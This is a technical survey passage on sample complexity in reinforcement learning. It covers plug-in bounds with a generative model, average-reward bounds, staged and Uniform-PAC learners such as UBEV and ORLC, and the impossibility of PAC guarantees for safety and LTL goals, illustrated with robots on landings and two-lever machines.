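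Kearns and Singh acknowledge that a learner can't make up for what they call "youthful mistakes" when reward is discounted, because early losses weigh most. Their guarantee for discounted reward therefore starts from the learner's current state. With average reward, the learner can recover from these mistakes, at least in MDPs where it can't get permanently stuck.

A more cautious algorithm could not both keep the guarantee and avoid the fall. A second building could look the same, except that the robot earns 1 per step at the bottom of the stairs. Taking the stairs there is worth 9, so for ε = 0.5, a robot that works on the landing forever makes a mistake at every step. Any learner with a PAC-MDP guarantee must therefore take the stairs in the second building with probability at least 1−δ. Until it does, it sees exactly the same things in both buildings, so it also takes the stairs in the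 first building with probability at least 1−δ.

A learner can limit its mistakes if it has prior information about the environment or a way to recover. If R-MAX is given an upper bound of 5 on the value of the stairs, the robot will keep working and never try them, provided its estimate of the value of working is reasonably accurate. If someone can carry the robot back up after each fall, it loses only one episode per fall and can try the stairs as often as it needs to.

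## How many samples are needed when a simulator can be queried at any state?

A learner with a generative model can sample the outcome of any action in any state, so it can learn what happens when a robot goes down a flight of stairs without sending a real robot down them. The learner therefore doesn't have to explore, and the remaining problem is estimation, or how many samples it needs before it can rely on a policy computed from them.

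Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, answered this up to a constant factor for learners that decide in advance how often to sample each state-action pair. With S states and A actions, the total is of order

SA · log(SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²).

The simplest possible method achieves it.

### The plug-in method

The plug-in method has three steps.

1. Draw n next states for every pair of state and action.
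2. Let P̂(s′ | s, a) be the share of the n draws for (s, a) that ended in s′.
3. Solve the MDP with P̂ in place of P, for instance by value iteration, and output its optimal policy π̂.

The MDP in the last step is called the empirical MDP. Kearns and Singh gave the first finite-sample bound for this method in the late 1990s, in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*. They showed that for fixed ε, δ and γ, the number of draws per pair needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of states. This went against a common argument for model-free learning, that a model-based learner must first acquire an accurate model.

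With 1,000 states and 100 draws per state-action pair, at least 900 of the estimated probabilities for each pair are zero. Kearns and Singh call such a model "a terrible approximation to the true transition probabilities", yet it can be good enough to find a near-optimal policy, because planning uses only the average value of the next state. Suppose an action leads to each of 1,000 states with equal probability, and their values lie between 0 and 10. The average value over 100 draws then has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, even though every estimated probability is wrong.

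### A simple bound

Let τ be the largest error, over all pairs, that results from averaging the true optimal values V* over the n draws instead of over the true distribution. Let Δ be the largest difference between the optimal action values of the empirical MDP and those of the real one. Both sets of values satisfy a Bellman equation. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves an error of at most γτ from the wrong probabilities and at most γΔ from the wrong values of the next states. So Δ ≤ γτ + γΔ, and therefore

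Δ ≤ γτ/(1−γ).

V* does not depend on the draws, so Hoeffding's inequality limits τ. The values range from 0 to 1/(1−γ), and allowing each pair a failure probability of δ/(SA) gives Δ ≤ ε whenever

n ≥ γ² · ln(2SA/δ) / (2(1−γ)⁴ε²).

For 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 39,000 draws per pair. But these draws only make the table of action values accurate. As with Q-learning, a policy read from the table can lose up to 2Δ/(1−γ), so getting an ε-optimal policy this way takes 15.7 million draws per pair, a number that grows with the sixth power of the horizon. Growth with the third power is enough for both the table and the policy.

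### Why the third power?

No method can do better than the third power. Consider a machine that earns 1 per step while it works and nothing once it has broken down. If it keeps working with probability q at each step, its value is 1/(1−γq). For γ = 0.9, raising q from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the value from 5.26 to 5.52. More generally, when q is close to γ, a change of order ε in the value corresponds to a change of order (1−γ)²ε in q. A single draw shows whether the machine survived one step, and its variance, q(1−q), is about 1−γ. To detect a difference in probability, a learner needs about as many draws as the variance divided by the square of the difference:

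(1−γ) / ((1−γ)²ε)² = 1/((1−γ)³ε²).

Chen and colleagues and Zurek and Chen both build their hardest MDPs from machines of this kind.

The third power is also sufficient, because the simple bound overestimates the effect of random transitions. It is calculated as if the value of the next state could vary over the full range of 1/(1−γ) at each of about 1/(1−γ) steps. But the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so its variance is at most 1/(1−γ)². This variance is the sum of the contributions of the random transitions, with later ones discounted, so all steps together contribute no more than the simple bound allows for one step.

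For γ = 0.99, the simple bound adds up 100 standard deviations of 100 each, for a total of 10,000. If the 100 variances add up to at most 10,000, the standard deviations add up to at most √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000. The bound on the estimation error is then ten times smaller, so the learner needs a hundredth of the draws, a reduction by one factor of 1/(1−γ). The proof needs Bernstein's inequality to get this reduction, because Hoeffding's does not use the variance. Zurek and Chen trace the variance calculation to Sobel (1982) and Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013).

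### Planning with the samples that chose the plan

The variance argument works for any policy fixed before sampling. The learner, however, chooses π̂ because it looks good in the empirical MDP, and some of that may be luck. If V̂ denotes values in the empirical MDP and π* is a truly optimal policy, the loss splits into three parts:

V* − V^π̂ = (V^π* − V̂^π*) + (V̂^π* − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂).

The first part concerns a fixed policy, and the middle part is never positive because π̂ is optimal in the empirical MDP. The last part is difficult because the same draws determine the estimated probabilities, the policy and its estimated value. Requiring the estimates to be accurate for every possible value function at once avoids this difficulty, but takes roughly S times as many draws.

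In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) proved a sample bound for estimating the action values that grows with the third power of 1/(1−γ). Their 2013 journal article extended the bound to the policy, but only for ε up to √(1/((1−γ)S)). With 100 states and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.32, so a user who is content with ε = 1 would have to draw the samples required for ε = 0.32, ten times as many as the formula gives for ε = 1.

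Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, raised the limit on ε to √(1/(1−γ)) by separating the draws for one state from the rest of the model. Li and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, covered every meaningful ε, but had to perturb the rewards slightly at random or plan conservatively. Their guarantee starts at about 1/(1−γ) draws per state-action pair, ignoring logarithms, and Chen and colleagues note that no learner can do better than guessing with fewer draws. Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that the method also works without either change, though with larger logarithmic factors, which they removed in a 2026 paper.

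All these bounds contain SA/((1−γ)³ε²). They differ in the range of ε and in the logarithm:

| Result | Guarantee for | Largest ε | The same for S = 100, γ = 0.9 | Logarithmic factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012 | Action values | 1 | 1 | log(SA/δ) |
| Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013 | Policy | √(1/((1−γ)S)) | 0.32 | log(SA/δ) |
| Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019 | Policy | √(1/(1−γ)) | 3.2 | log(SA/((1−γ)δ)) |
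| Li and colleagues, 2020 | Policy, perturbed rewards | 1/(1−γ) | 10 | log(SA/((1−γ)εδ)) |
| Zurek and Chen, 2025 | Policy | 1/(1−γ) | 10 | log³(SA/((1−γ)εδ)) |
| Zurek and Chen, 2026 | Both | 1/(1−γ) | 10 | log(SA/δ) |

The difficulty does not arise if every run ends after L steps and the learner draws separate samples for each step. Planning then works backward from the last step, so the values it uses at any step depend only on the draws for later steps. Chen and colleagues report that the plain plug-in method needs on the order of SAL⁴/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, and that this is the best possible. The power of L is four because the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, which multiplies the number to estimate by L.

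### Trapping the error between two points

To remove the remaining logarithms, Zurek and Chen refined the method of Agarwal, Kakade and Yang. For one pair (s, a), the quantity to control is

e = Σ_s′ [ P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a) ] · V̂*(s′),

where V̂* is the optimal value in the empirical MDP. Bernstein's inequality does not apply directly, because V̂* depends on the draws for (s, a).

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang replace s with a state that has no exit and a fixed value u. The values V_u in this altered MDP do not depend on any draws from s, so Bernstein's inequality applies to them. If u equals V̂*(s), then V_u equals V̂*. Since V̂*(s) is not known in advance, they apply the inequality at every point of a grid of possible u. The number of grid points grows with the effective horizon, and the bound includes the logarithm of that number.

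Zurek and Chen need only two points. They define

φ(u) = (u − r(s, a))/γ − Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_u(s′),

and φ̂(u) in the same way with P̂ in place of P. Both functions increase with u, because raising u by 1 raises the first term by 1/γ, which is more than 1, and the sum by at most 1. If the optimal policy of the empirical MDP takes action a in s, φ̂ is zero at û = V̂*(s). (If it doesn't, one can delete the action from the empirical MDP without changing V̂*, which is then independent of the draws for this pair.) At û, the difference φ(û) − φ̂(û) is exactly e, and since φ̂(û) = 0, we get φ(û) = e.

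Let u₋ and u₊ satisfy φ(u₋) = −B and φ(u₊) = B, where B is slightly larger than the likely sampling error at those points. With high probability, φ̂ is then negative at u₋ and positive at u₊, so its zero û lies between them. Since φ is increasing, φ(û) lies between −B and B, and so does e.

Suppose the machine survives a step with probability 0.90, but it survives in 91% of the draws. With γ = 0.9, φ(u) = (u−1)/0.9 − 0.90u, which is zero at 5.26, while φ̂ is zero at û = 5.52. The error e is 0.01 × 5.52 = 0.055, and φ(û) is also 0.055. For B = 0.1, the two points are 4.79 and 5.74. φ̂ is −0.15 at the first and 0.04 at the second, so û lies between them.

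### What the lower bound does not cover

Zurek and Chen's lower bound has the same form as their upper bound, including the factor log(SA/δ). In their hard MDPs, every state except one has a default action and A−1 alternatives. One alternative in one state is slightly better than the default, and all the others are slightly worse. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 297 alternatives to check. Samples from one alternative give no information about the others, and the more alternatives there are, the more likely one is to look good by chance.

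The proof assumes the number of draws for each pair is fixed before sampling starts. An adaptive learner could stop sampling a setting that already looks bad and use the draws elsewhere. For adaptive learners, the best lower bound that Zurek and Chen list has log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ). With 400 pairs and δ = 0.05, these logarithms are about 3 and 9, so adaptive sampling might reduce the number of draws by a factor of three here, ignoring constants. Adaptive sampling does achieve the log(1/δ) dependence in bandit problems, where an algorithm that repeatedly discards the worse half of K levers needs only on the order of (K/ε²)·log(1/δ) pulls.

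In 2013, Azar, Munos and Kappen stated a lower bound with a log(SA/δ) factor for adaptive sampling, but Zurek and Chen found gaps in the proof. For example, the proof treats samples from other state-action pairs as irrelevant to the value of a given pair, even though several pairs in its MDPs share an unknown parameter.

### Sixteen million draws per pair

Zurek and Chen's upper bound has an explicit constant. With probability at least 1−δ, the plug-in policy is ε-optimal from every state if the learner draws

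n = 37² · log(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples for each pair, rounded up. For 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 11.76 and n is about 16.1 million. All 400 pairs together need 6.4 billion draws. A simulator that produces a million transitions per second would take almost two hours, and one that produces a thousand per second would take 75 days. For γ = 0.99, both times are a thousand times longer. Planning is cheap by comparison. The policy only has to be optimal in the empirical MDP to within 1/((1−γ)n), and fewer than 200 passes of value iteration achieve this for γ = 0.9.

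The user can calculate this number before the first draw, and it holds for every MDP of this size, but a smaller number is provably enough. By the simulation lemma, if the model's transition probabilities for each state-action pair are within 0.0056 of the true ones in total variation distance, the model gives the value of every policy to within 0.5, so the plug-in policy loses at most 1. A standard bound on the error of sampled frequencies shows that about 1.3 million draws per pair are enough for that accuracy. This cruder bound grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas Zurek and Chen's bound per pair grows only logarithmically. With 10,000 states, the cruder bound gives 113 million draws per pair and theirs gives 22 million.

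The known lower bounds are much smaller. A bound by Chen and colleagues implies that for ε = 0.3 and otherwise the same values, any method that outputs a deterministic policy after 12 draws per pair fails with probability at least 1/4 on some MDP. The cruder upper bound for ε = 0.3 is 14 million, so the hardest MDP requires at least 13 draws per pair and at most 14 million. "Optimal up to constant factors" therefore describes how the number of draws grows. In the worst case, halving ε multiplies it by four, and a tenfold horizon multiplies it by a thousand.

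The formula is a poor guide to how many samples the plug-in policy needs to become good in a particular MDP. If every action has only one possible outcome, one draw per state-action pair gives the transition probabilities exactly. Steier notes that bounds tailored to an MDP can be much smaller than worst-case bounds when the optimal policy is clearly better than the alternatives. But the tailored bounds depend on the gaps in value between actions, which the learner does not know beforehand.

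### Average reward

One can also judge a robot that works around the clock by its long-run average reward per step, called the gain. The gain has no discount factor and therefore no effective horizon, so bounds need another measure of how long a bad position can matter. Zurek and Chen give bounds in terms of two such measures.

The diameter D is the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. In the four-state corridor, D is 3, the number of moves from state 1 to state 4. If the robot can fall down a staircase and never return, D is infinite.

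The bias span H measures how much the starting state affects the total reward of an optimal policy. Two long runs from different states may have the same average reward but totals that differ by a fixed amount, and H is the largest such difference. In the corridor, a robot that starts in state 1 misses three rewards of 1 compared with one that starts in state 4, so H is 3. H never exceeds D, because a robot in the worse state can travel to the better one and misses at most 1 per step on the way, but it can be much smaller. If a remote wing takes 1,000 steps to reach but gives rewards just as high as the rest of the building, D is at least 1,000, while H may be close to 0.

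For an average reward within ε of the best, Zurek and Chen prove these bounds on the total number of samples, up to constants:

- SAH · log(SA/δ)/ε², if the learner solves the empirical MDP with a suitable discount factor
- SAD · log(SA/δ)/ε², if it maximizes the average reward in the empirical MDP directly

The first bound follows from the discounted one. A loss of ε per step corresponds to a discounted loss of ε/(1−γ). In a refined version of the discounted bound, H replaces one of the three factors of 1/(1−γ), and substituting ε/(1−γ) for the discounted loss cancels the other two. The two-point argument matters most for average reward because the discount factor must approach 1 as ε shrinks, so any logarithm of the horizon in the discounted bound would become a logarithm of 1/ε in the average-reward bound. A matching lower bound of order SAD·log(SA/δ)/ε² shows that both results are optimal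 for their classes, again only if the learner fixes the number of draws in advance.

The proven constants are even larger than in the discounted case. For 100 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and H = D = 10, the guarantee for direct maximization requires 62 million draws per state-action pair, and the guarantee for the discounted route requires 7.1 billion. With these constants, the bound with H is smaller only if D is more than about 110 times H. Zurek and Chen did not try to make the constants small.

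The discounted route also requires an upper bound on H to choose the discount factor, while the direct method runs without one. But to calculate in advance how many samples are enough, users of either method need a bound on H or D, and both quantities depend on the unknown transition probabilities. In the building with the rarely visited wing, D grows without limit as slips become rarer. No algorithm has a sample bound for average reward that depends only on the size of the MDP.

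## Can one algorithm have both guarantees?

For discounted reward, a user can calculate from the size of the MDP alone how many samples are enough for any ε and δ. A learner can therefore easily achieve both guarantees for its output policies by running a PAC method repeatedly, each time with a smaller ε and δ.

### Running a PAC method in stages

Take any method that stops after at most N(ε, δ) samples and outputs a policy that is ε-optimal with probability at least 1−δ, in every MDP of the given size. With a generative model, the plug-in method will do. With a reset-and-step simulator, Fiechter's algorithm will. The staged learner then works as follows:

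1. In stage k = 1, 2, 3, …, it runs the method on fresh samples with ε and δ both equal to 2^−k.
2. When the stage ends, it adopts the resulting policy and outputs it until the next stage ends. Before the end of stage 1, it outputs any policy.

Stage k fails if its policy is not 2^−k-optimal, which happens with probability at most 2^−k. The expected number of failed stages is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Since this expectation is finite, the number of failed stages is finite with probability 1 (the Borel–Cantelli lemma). After the last failed stage, the policy from stage k falls short of the optimum by at most 2^−k, which tends to 0, so the output policies converge in the limit.

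For the PAC guarantee, fix any ε and δ, and let K be the first stage with 2^−K ≤ ε and 2^(1−K) ≤ δ. The chance that stage K or any later stage fails is at most

2^−K + 2^−(K+1) + 2^−(K+2) + … = 2^(1−K) ≤ δ.

If none of them fails, every policy from the end of stage K onward is ε-optimal, so the number of mistakes is at most N(1/2, 1/2) + N(1/4, 1/4) + … + N(2^−K, 2^−K). This sum does not depend on the transition probabilities, so a single run has a PAC guarantee for every ε and δ, although the learner is given neither as input. The sum also limits when the last mistake can occur.

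It isn't enough for the failure probabilities to tend to 0. With δ = 1/k in stage k, their sum is infinite, and if the stages failed independently with exactly these probabilities, infinitely many would fail with probability 1. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses ε = 1/k and δ = 1/k², so at most π²/6, or about 1.6, stages fail on average. (The proof there is for average reward, and its stages also raise the discount factor.)

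### What the stages cost

On a two-lever machine with γ = 0.9, the algorithm must find, in stage k, a lever whose average payoff per pull is within 0.1 × 2^−k of the better lever's. By Hoeffding's inequality, it is enough to pull each lever 100·k·ln 2·4^k times and choose the one with the higher observed average.

| Stage | ε and δ | Pulls of each lever | Total pulls so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 278 | 556 |
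| 2 | 1/4 | 2,219 | 4,994 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 13,309 | 31,612 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 70,979 | 173,570 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 354,892 | 883,354 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1,703,479 | 4,290,312 |

For ε = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the guarantee takes effect only after stage 6, or 4.3 million pulls. A learner given ε and the confidence level in advance needs 2,398 pulls. The staged learner needs more because it can't become more confident without also becoming more accurate. If the user fixes δ beforehand and the learner uses δ·2^−k in stage k, the chance that any stage fails is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, stage 1 takes 2,952 pulls in total, and with 95% confidence every later output policy is 0.5-optimal. The learner still converges with probability 1.

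The learner can also keep the samples from earlier stages, as *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* suggests. The proof adds up failure probabilities, so the stages don't have to be independent. Keeping the samples would save about a fifth of the pulls in the table.

However accurate its output becomes, this learner pulls the worse lever half of the time, forever.

### Uniform-PAC

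Dann and colleagues study what can be guaranteed about executed policies when the learner acts in episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let Δ_k be the amount by which the policy executed in episode k falls short of the optimum, and let N_ε be the number of episodes with Δ_k > ε. An ordinary PAC bound limits N_ε for one ε chosen in advance. A learner is Uniform-PAC for a given δ if there is a polynomial F such that

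P( N_ε ≤ F(S, A, H, 1/ε, log(1/δ)) for every ε > 0 ) ≥ 1−δ.

Because "for every ε" is inside the probability, all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1−δ. When they do, the learner makes only finitely many mistakes at each ε, so its executed policies converge to the optimum. The learner also has an ordinary PAC guarantee for every ε.

A bound on regret follows too. The regret after T episodes, R(T), is the sum Δ₁ + … + Δ_T. One can also compute it by counting, for each ε, how many of the T episodes fall short by more than ε, and integrating over ε:

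R(T) ≤ ∫₀^H min(T, F(ε)) dε.

If F(ε) = C/ε², the parts of the integral below and above ε = √(C/T) are each at most √(CT), so the regret is at most 2√(CT). No learner's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than √T.

Ordinary PAC bounds give much weaker regret bounds. A learner that makes at most C/ε² mistakes may lose H in each and ε in every other episode, so its regret can be as large as CH/ε² + εT, which grows linearly with T. Someone who knows T in advance can choose ε to balance the two terms, but the regret is still of order T^(2/3).

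A regret bound does not imply a PAC bound either. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021) gives the example of a learner that loses 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and nothing in the others. Its regret over T episodes never exceeds √T, but it makes infinitely many mistakes and does not converge.

These definitions do not apply directly to a learner that follows a single stream of experience. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an episode can be ε-optimal as a whole even if some of its steps are not.

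### UBEV

Dann and colleagues also gave the first algorithm with a nontrivial Uniform-PAC guarantee, UBEV ("upper bounding the expected next state value"). Like R-MAX, it is optimistic, but it replans after every episode and never stops using new data. For each state, action and step t of the episode, it counts the number of tries n and computes the width

φ = √( (2·ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n ),

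where ln ln n counts as 0 for n below 3. It adds φ to the average observed reward and (H−t)φ to the estimated value of the next state, caps both at their largest possible values, and chooses the action with the highest sum. It plans backward from the last step of the episode.

The guarantee depends on the iterated logarithm ln ln n. Earlier algorithms that keep learning use a width like √(ln k / n), where k is the number of the current episode. This width grows while the learner isn't taking an action. Suppose the left lever pays 0.1 less than the right one, and the learner has pulled the left lever 1,000 times. Its width √(ln k / 1,000) reaches 0.1 at around episode 22,000, and the learner then tries it again (ignoring the much smaller width for the right lever). After 3,000 pulls, the width doesn't reach 0.1 until about episode 10¹³. The retries become rarer but never end, and for small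 ε each one is a mistake.

UBEV's width depends only on n, so it stays the same until the learner tries the action again. It must be wide enough to cover the errors at all sample sizes at once. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an average of n observations differs from its mean by about √(2σ²·ln ln n / n) infinitely often, where σ² is the variance of a single observation. A width that shrinks faster than this would eventually fail to cover the error. The ln ln n factor adds little width, since it is 2.6 for a million observations and 3.3 for a trillion.

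Up to logarithmic factors, UBEV makes at most on the order of SAH⁴/ε² mistakes when ε is below 1/(S²A), and at most S times as many otherwise. The lower bound for small ε is on the order of SAH³/ε², so UBEV is within a factor of H of the best possible there.

Dann and colleagues compared UBEV with other algorithms on random MDPs with 5, 50 and 200 states, 3 actions and 10 steps per episode, over 10 million episodes. UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCBVI that differed from it essentially only in having ln k in its widths. Some of the PAC algorithms would never have changed their policy, so the researchers cut the number of samples these algorithms wait for, by a factor of 1,000 for Delayed Q-learning and a million for another algorithm. These changes voided the guarantees. The published curves come from a single run, but runs with other random seeds looked similar.

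### Better bounds and stronger promises

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm called ORLC that lowers the bound to SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε, up to logarithmic factors, for MDPs whose transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode. For small ε, this is the best possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 5 states, 3 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.01, the bound is 22.5 million episodes, compared with 1.5 billion for UBEV's more general bound.

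ORLC also reports a certificate before each episode, which is an upper limit on how far the policy it is about to execute falls short. It computes an optimistic estimate of the optimal value and a pessimistic estimate of the policy's own value, and reports the difference. With probability at least 1−δ, all certificates are correct, and the number of certificates above ε obeys the same bound as the number of mistakes. A user who wants one policy to deploy can therefore wait for a certificate below ε, and doesn't have to pick an episode at random. (If only one policy is ε-optimal, there is another way. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) notes that a learner with at most N mistakes must have played that policy more often than any other after 2N+1 episodes.)

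Other work extends Uniform-PAC to environments with too many states for a table. Work by He and colleagues assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, and proves a bound of order d³H⁵/ε² up to logarithmic factors. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) covers more general function classes. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) assumes only that the action values of every policy are approximately linear in the features, but it requires deterministic transitions. Steier lists kernel methods and over-parameterized models, such as large neural networks, as open cases.

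A Uniform-PAC learner may still execute a very bad policy very late. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a guarantee that, with probability at least 1−δ, the shortfall in every episode t stays below a known function of t that tends to 0. This also limits how late the last mistake can occur. For bandits, learners that permanently discard bad levers achieve the best possible rate, about 1/√t, but lil'UCB, a well-known optimistic algorithm, does not. For MDPs, the paper's algorithm also achieves 1/√t up to logarithmic factors, but it has to go through all A^(SH) deterministic policies. With 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, there are about 7 × 10²³ policies.

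### Two machines that a learner can confuse

All of these guarantees allow the learner to fail forever with probability δ. Dann and colleagues show that something like this is unavoidable by proving that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and an expected regret that grows more slowly than T on all two-lever machines.

Suppose the left lever pays with probability 0.55 on both machines A and B, while the right lever pays with probability 0.5 on A and 0.6 on B. Each episode is a single pull. Let ε = 0.04, so every pull of the right lever on machine A is a mistake. If a learner has a PAC bound of N mistakes with 95% confidence, it pulls the right lever on machine A at most N times in at least 95% of runs.

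The same run could have happened on machine B. A pull of the right lever pays with probability 0.5 on A and 0.6 on B, and doesn't pay with probability 0.5 on A and 0.4 on B. Each result is therefore at least 0.8 times as likely on B as on A, while the left lever behaves identically on both. So on machine B, the learner pulls the right lever at most N times with probability at least

0.95 × 0.8^N.

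In those runs it pulls the worse lever in all other episodes, losing 0.05 each time. For N = 100, the chance of such a run is 2 in 10 billion by the formula, but this chance does not shrink as T grows, so the expected regret is eventually proportional to T.

The argument also rules out an asymptotic guarantee for a learner judged by the lever it pulls, even if it has no PAC bound. To converge on machine A with probability 1, the learner must eventually stop pulling the right-hand lever, so for some number N, it pulls that lever at most N times in at least half of all runs. By the same comparison, it has a positive chance of staying with the worse lever forever on machine B. Such a learner can therefore achieve at most convergence with probability 1−δ, which Uniform-PAC provides.

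### Judging a policy that tosses a coin

The proof counts pulls of the worse lever, and each such pull is a mistake only if the learner's policy in that episode always pulls that lever. Dann and colleagues use deterministic policies, so this condition holds. The result changes if the learner may use a randomized policy and we judge the learner by that policy's average value.

Suppose that in episode k, a learner explores with probability 1/√k by pulling one of two levers at random, and otherwise pulls the lever with the higher average payout in its exploratory pulls. Let g be the difference between the levers' payout probabilities. When the learner favors the better lever, its policy falls short of optimal by g/(2√k), which is at most ε from episode 1/(4ε²) onward.

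The learner has explored each lever about √k times by episode k. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that it favors the worse lever by about exp(−g²√k), ignoring the small chance that it has explored unusually little. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, the learner favors the worse lever only finitely often and the values of its policies converge.

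It also has a PAC bound. If g is at most ε, no policy is a mistake. If g is larger, then after on the order of log²(1/(εδ))/ε⁴ episodes, the chance of ever favoring the worse lever again is below δ. Neither this number of episodes nor 1/(4ε²) depends on the payout probabilities. The expected regret is at most of order T^(3/4), which grows faster than √T but is still sublinear.

This learner is even Uniform-PAC, because if it favors the better lever of a given machine from a certain episode on, the bounds for all ε hold on that machine. Liu and colleagues infer from the theorem that no Uniform-PAC algorithm can have sublinear expected regret. This is correct for bandits if each policy is a single lever, but their MDP policies may be randomized, and the coin-tossing learner is a counterexample in that setting.

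The same idea works for any MDP with episodes of H steps. The learner uses episode k for the staged construction with probability 1/√k, and otherwise runs the construction's latest output policy. The expected return of this mixture is at most H/√k below that of the output policy. The staged construction gets about 2√T of the first T episodes, so if it needs M episodes to reach some accuracy, the whole procedure needs about M²/4 episodes.

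For learning in episodes, these combinations are possible:

| What is judged | Convergence with probability 1 and a PAC bound | Sublinear expected regret and a PAC bound |
|---|---|---|
| Output policies | Yes | Does not apply |
| Executed policies, deterministic | No, only convergence with probability 1−δ | No |
| Executed policies, randomized and judged by average value | Yes | Yes |

The exploratory pulls still happen when the learner is judged by average value. In its first million episodes, the coin-tossing learner pulls the worse lever about 1,000 times to explore, and it never stops exploring. If the levers are two treatments, some patients will always receive the worse one because of a coin toss. A Uniform-PAC learner that chooses deterministically eventually stops giving the worse treatment, except that with probability up to δ it settles on that treatment for everyone.

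## For which goals is a PAC guarantee impossible?

The PAC-MDP guarantees so far have been for discounted reward or fixed-length episodes, where events in the distant future count for little or nothing. But people may have goals with no time limit, such as a robot never falling down the stairs or eventually reaching its charging dock. No learning algorithm can have a PAC-MDP guarantee for goals like these.

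### Goals without a deadline

Theorists distinguish several kinds of goals that concern the whole infinite run of a system:

- Safety: the system never enters a bad state. For example, the robot never falls down the stairs.
- Reachability: the system enters a target state at some point. For example, the robot eventually reaches its dock.
- Limit-average reward: the gain, or long-run average reward per step, is as high as possible. For example, the robot makes as many deliveries per hour as it can over an unlimited working life.

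Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express safety, reachability and many combinations of the two. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 to describe the correct behavior of programs. An LTL formula combines simple statements about the current state using "and", "or", "not" and a few operators for time: X (in the next step), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write three standard control exercises in LTL. Balancing a pole on a cart is "G up", driving a car up a hill is "F goal", and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is "F G up".

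For all of these except limit-average reward, a policy's value is again the probability of meeting the goal.

### Small errors, large losses

Alur and colleagues call a goal robust if planning in a slightly wrong model still gives a good policy. More precisely, for every MDP and every ε there must be a tolerance such that, if all transition probabilities in the model are within that tolerance of the true ones, any policy that is optimal in the model is ε-optimal in the true MDP. Discounted reward is robust by the simulation lemma, but safety is not.

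Suppose a robot stands on a landing and earns 1 per step until it falls, with γ = 0.9. Standing there is worth 10 if the robot never slips and 9.9999 if it slips with probability one in a million at each step, so a model error of one in a million hardly matters.

Now suppose the robot's goal is never to fall. If it never slips on the landing, staying there keeps it safe with probability 1. If it slips with probability one in a million at each step, it eventually falls with probability 1, so staying has value 0. Suppose it can also cross a plank that breaks half of the time and otherwise leads to a place where it is safe forever. If the robot never slips in reality but the model includes the one-in-a-million slip probability, the best plan in the model is to cross the plank, which loses half of the achievable value. Making the model's error a thousand times smaller doesn't reduce this loss.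 In an example from Alur and colleagues, the optimal policy in the slightly wrong model has a value of 0 in reality, where the optimum is 1.

So planning in an estimated model can fail for safety goals. Alur and colleagues prove the stronger result that no PAC-MDP algorithm for safety goals exists.

### Two buildings that look the same

The proof uses two MDPs, which we can picture as two buildings. In each, the robot starts on a left landing. It can stay there or cross to a right landing, but once it crosses it can't return. The goal is never to fall.

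- In building 1, the left landing is secure. On the right landing, the robot falls with probability η at each step.
- In building 2, the right landing is secure. On the left landing, the robot falls with probability η at each step that it stays there.

The optimal value is 1 in both buildings, but for ε below 1/2, no policy is ε-optimal in both, even if it uses memory or randomizes. A policy that is ε-optimal in building 1 must stay on the left landing forever with probability at least 1−ε, because any run that crosses to the right landing there eventually ends in a fall. In building 2, the robot sees the same things until it slips, so the policy behaves the same way until then. With probability at least 1−ε, it keeps the robot on the left landing until the robot falls. The policy's value in building 2 is therefore at most ε, which is less than the 1−ε needed for ε-optimality.

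Suppose someone claims a PAC-MDP guarantee with at most 1,000 mistakes at 90% confidence. The two buildings have the same size and the same goal, so the bound must hold in both.

The learner takes at most one sample in each of its first 2,001 iterations. If η is 5 in 100,000, it sees no slip during these iterations with probability at least 0.99995^2,001, or about 90.5%. It also keeps to its bound of 1,000 mistakes with probability at least 90%. In each building, both therefore happen with probability at least 80%.

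Finally, imagine a third building in which neither landing ever gives way. Any sequence of events without slips is at least as likely there as in buildings 1 and 2. If the learner runs in the third building, then with probability at least 80%, at most 1,000 of its first 2,001 output policies would be mistakes in building 1. The same is true for building 2. But each of the 2,001 policies is a mistake in at least one of the two buildings, so the two counts add up to at least 2,001 and can't both be 1,000 or less. The probabilities of these two events therefore can't add up to more than 100%, yet they add up to at least 160%, so the claimed guarantee is impossible.

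A larger bound fails in the same way. A bound of one million mistakes fails if the slip probability is about 5 in 100 million.

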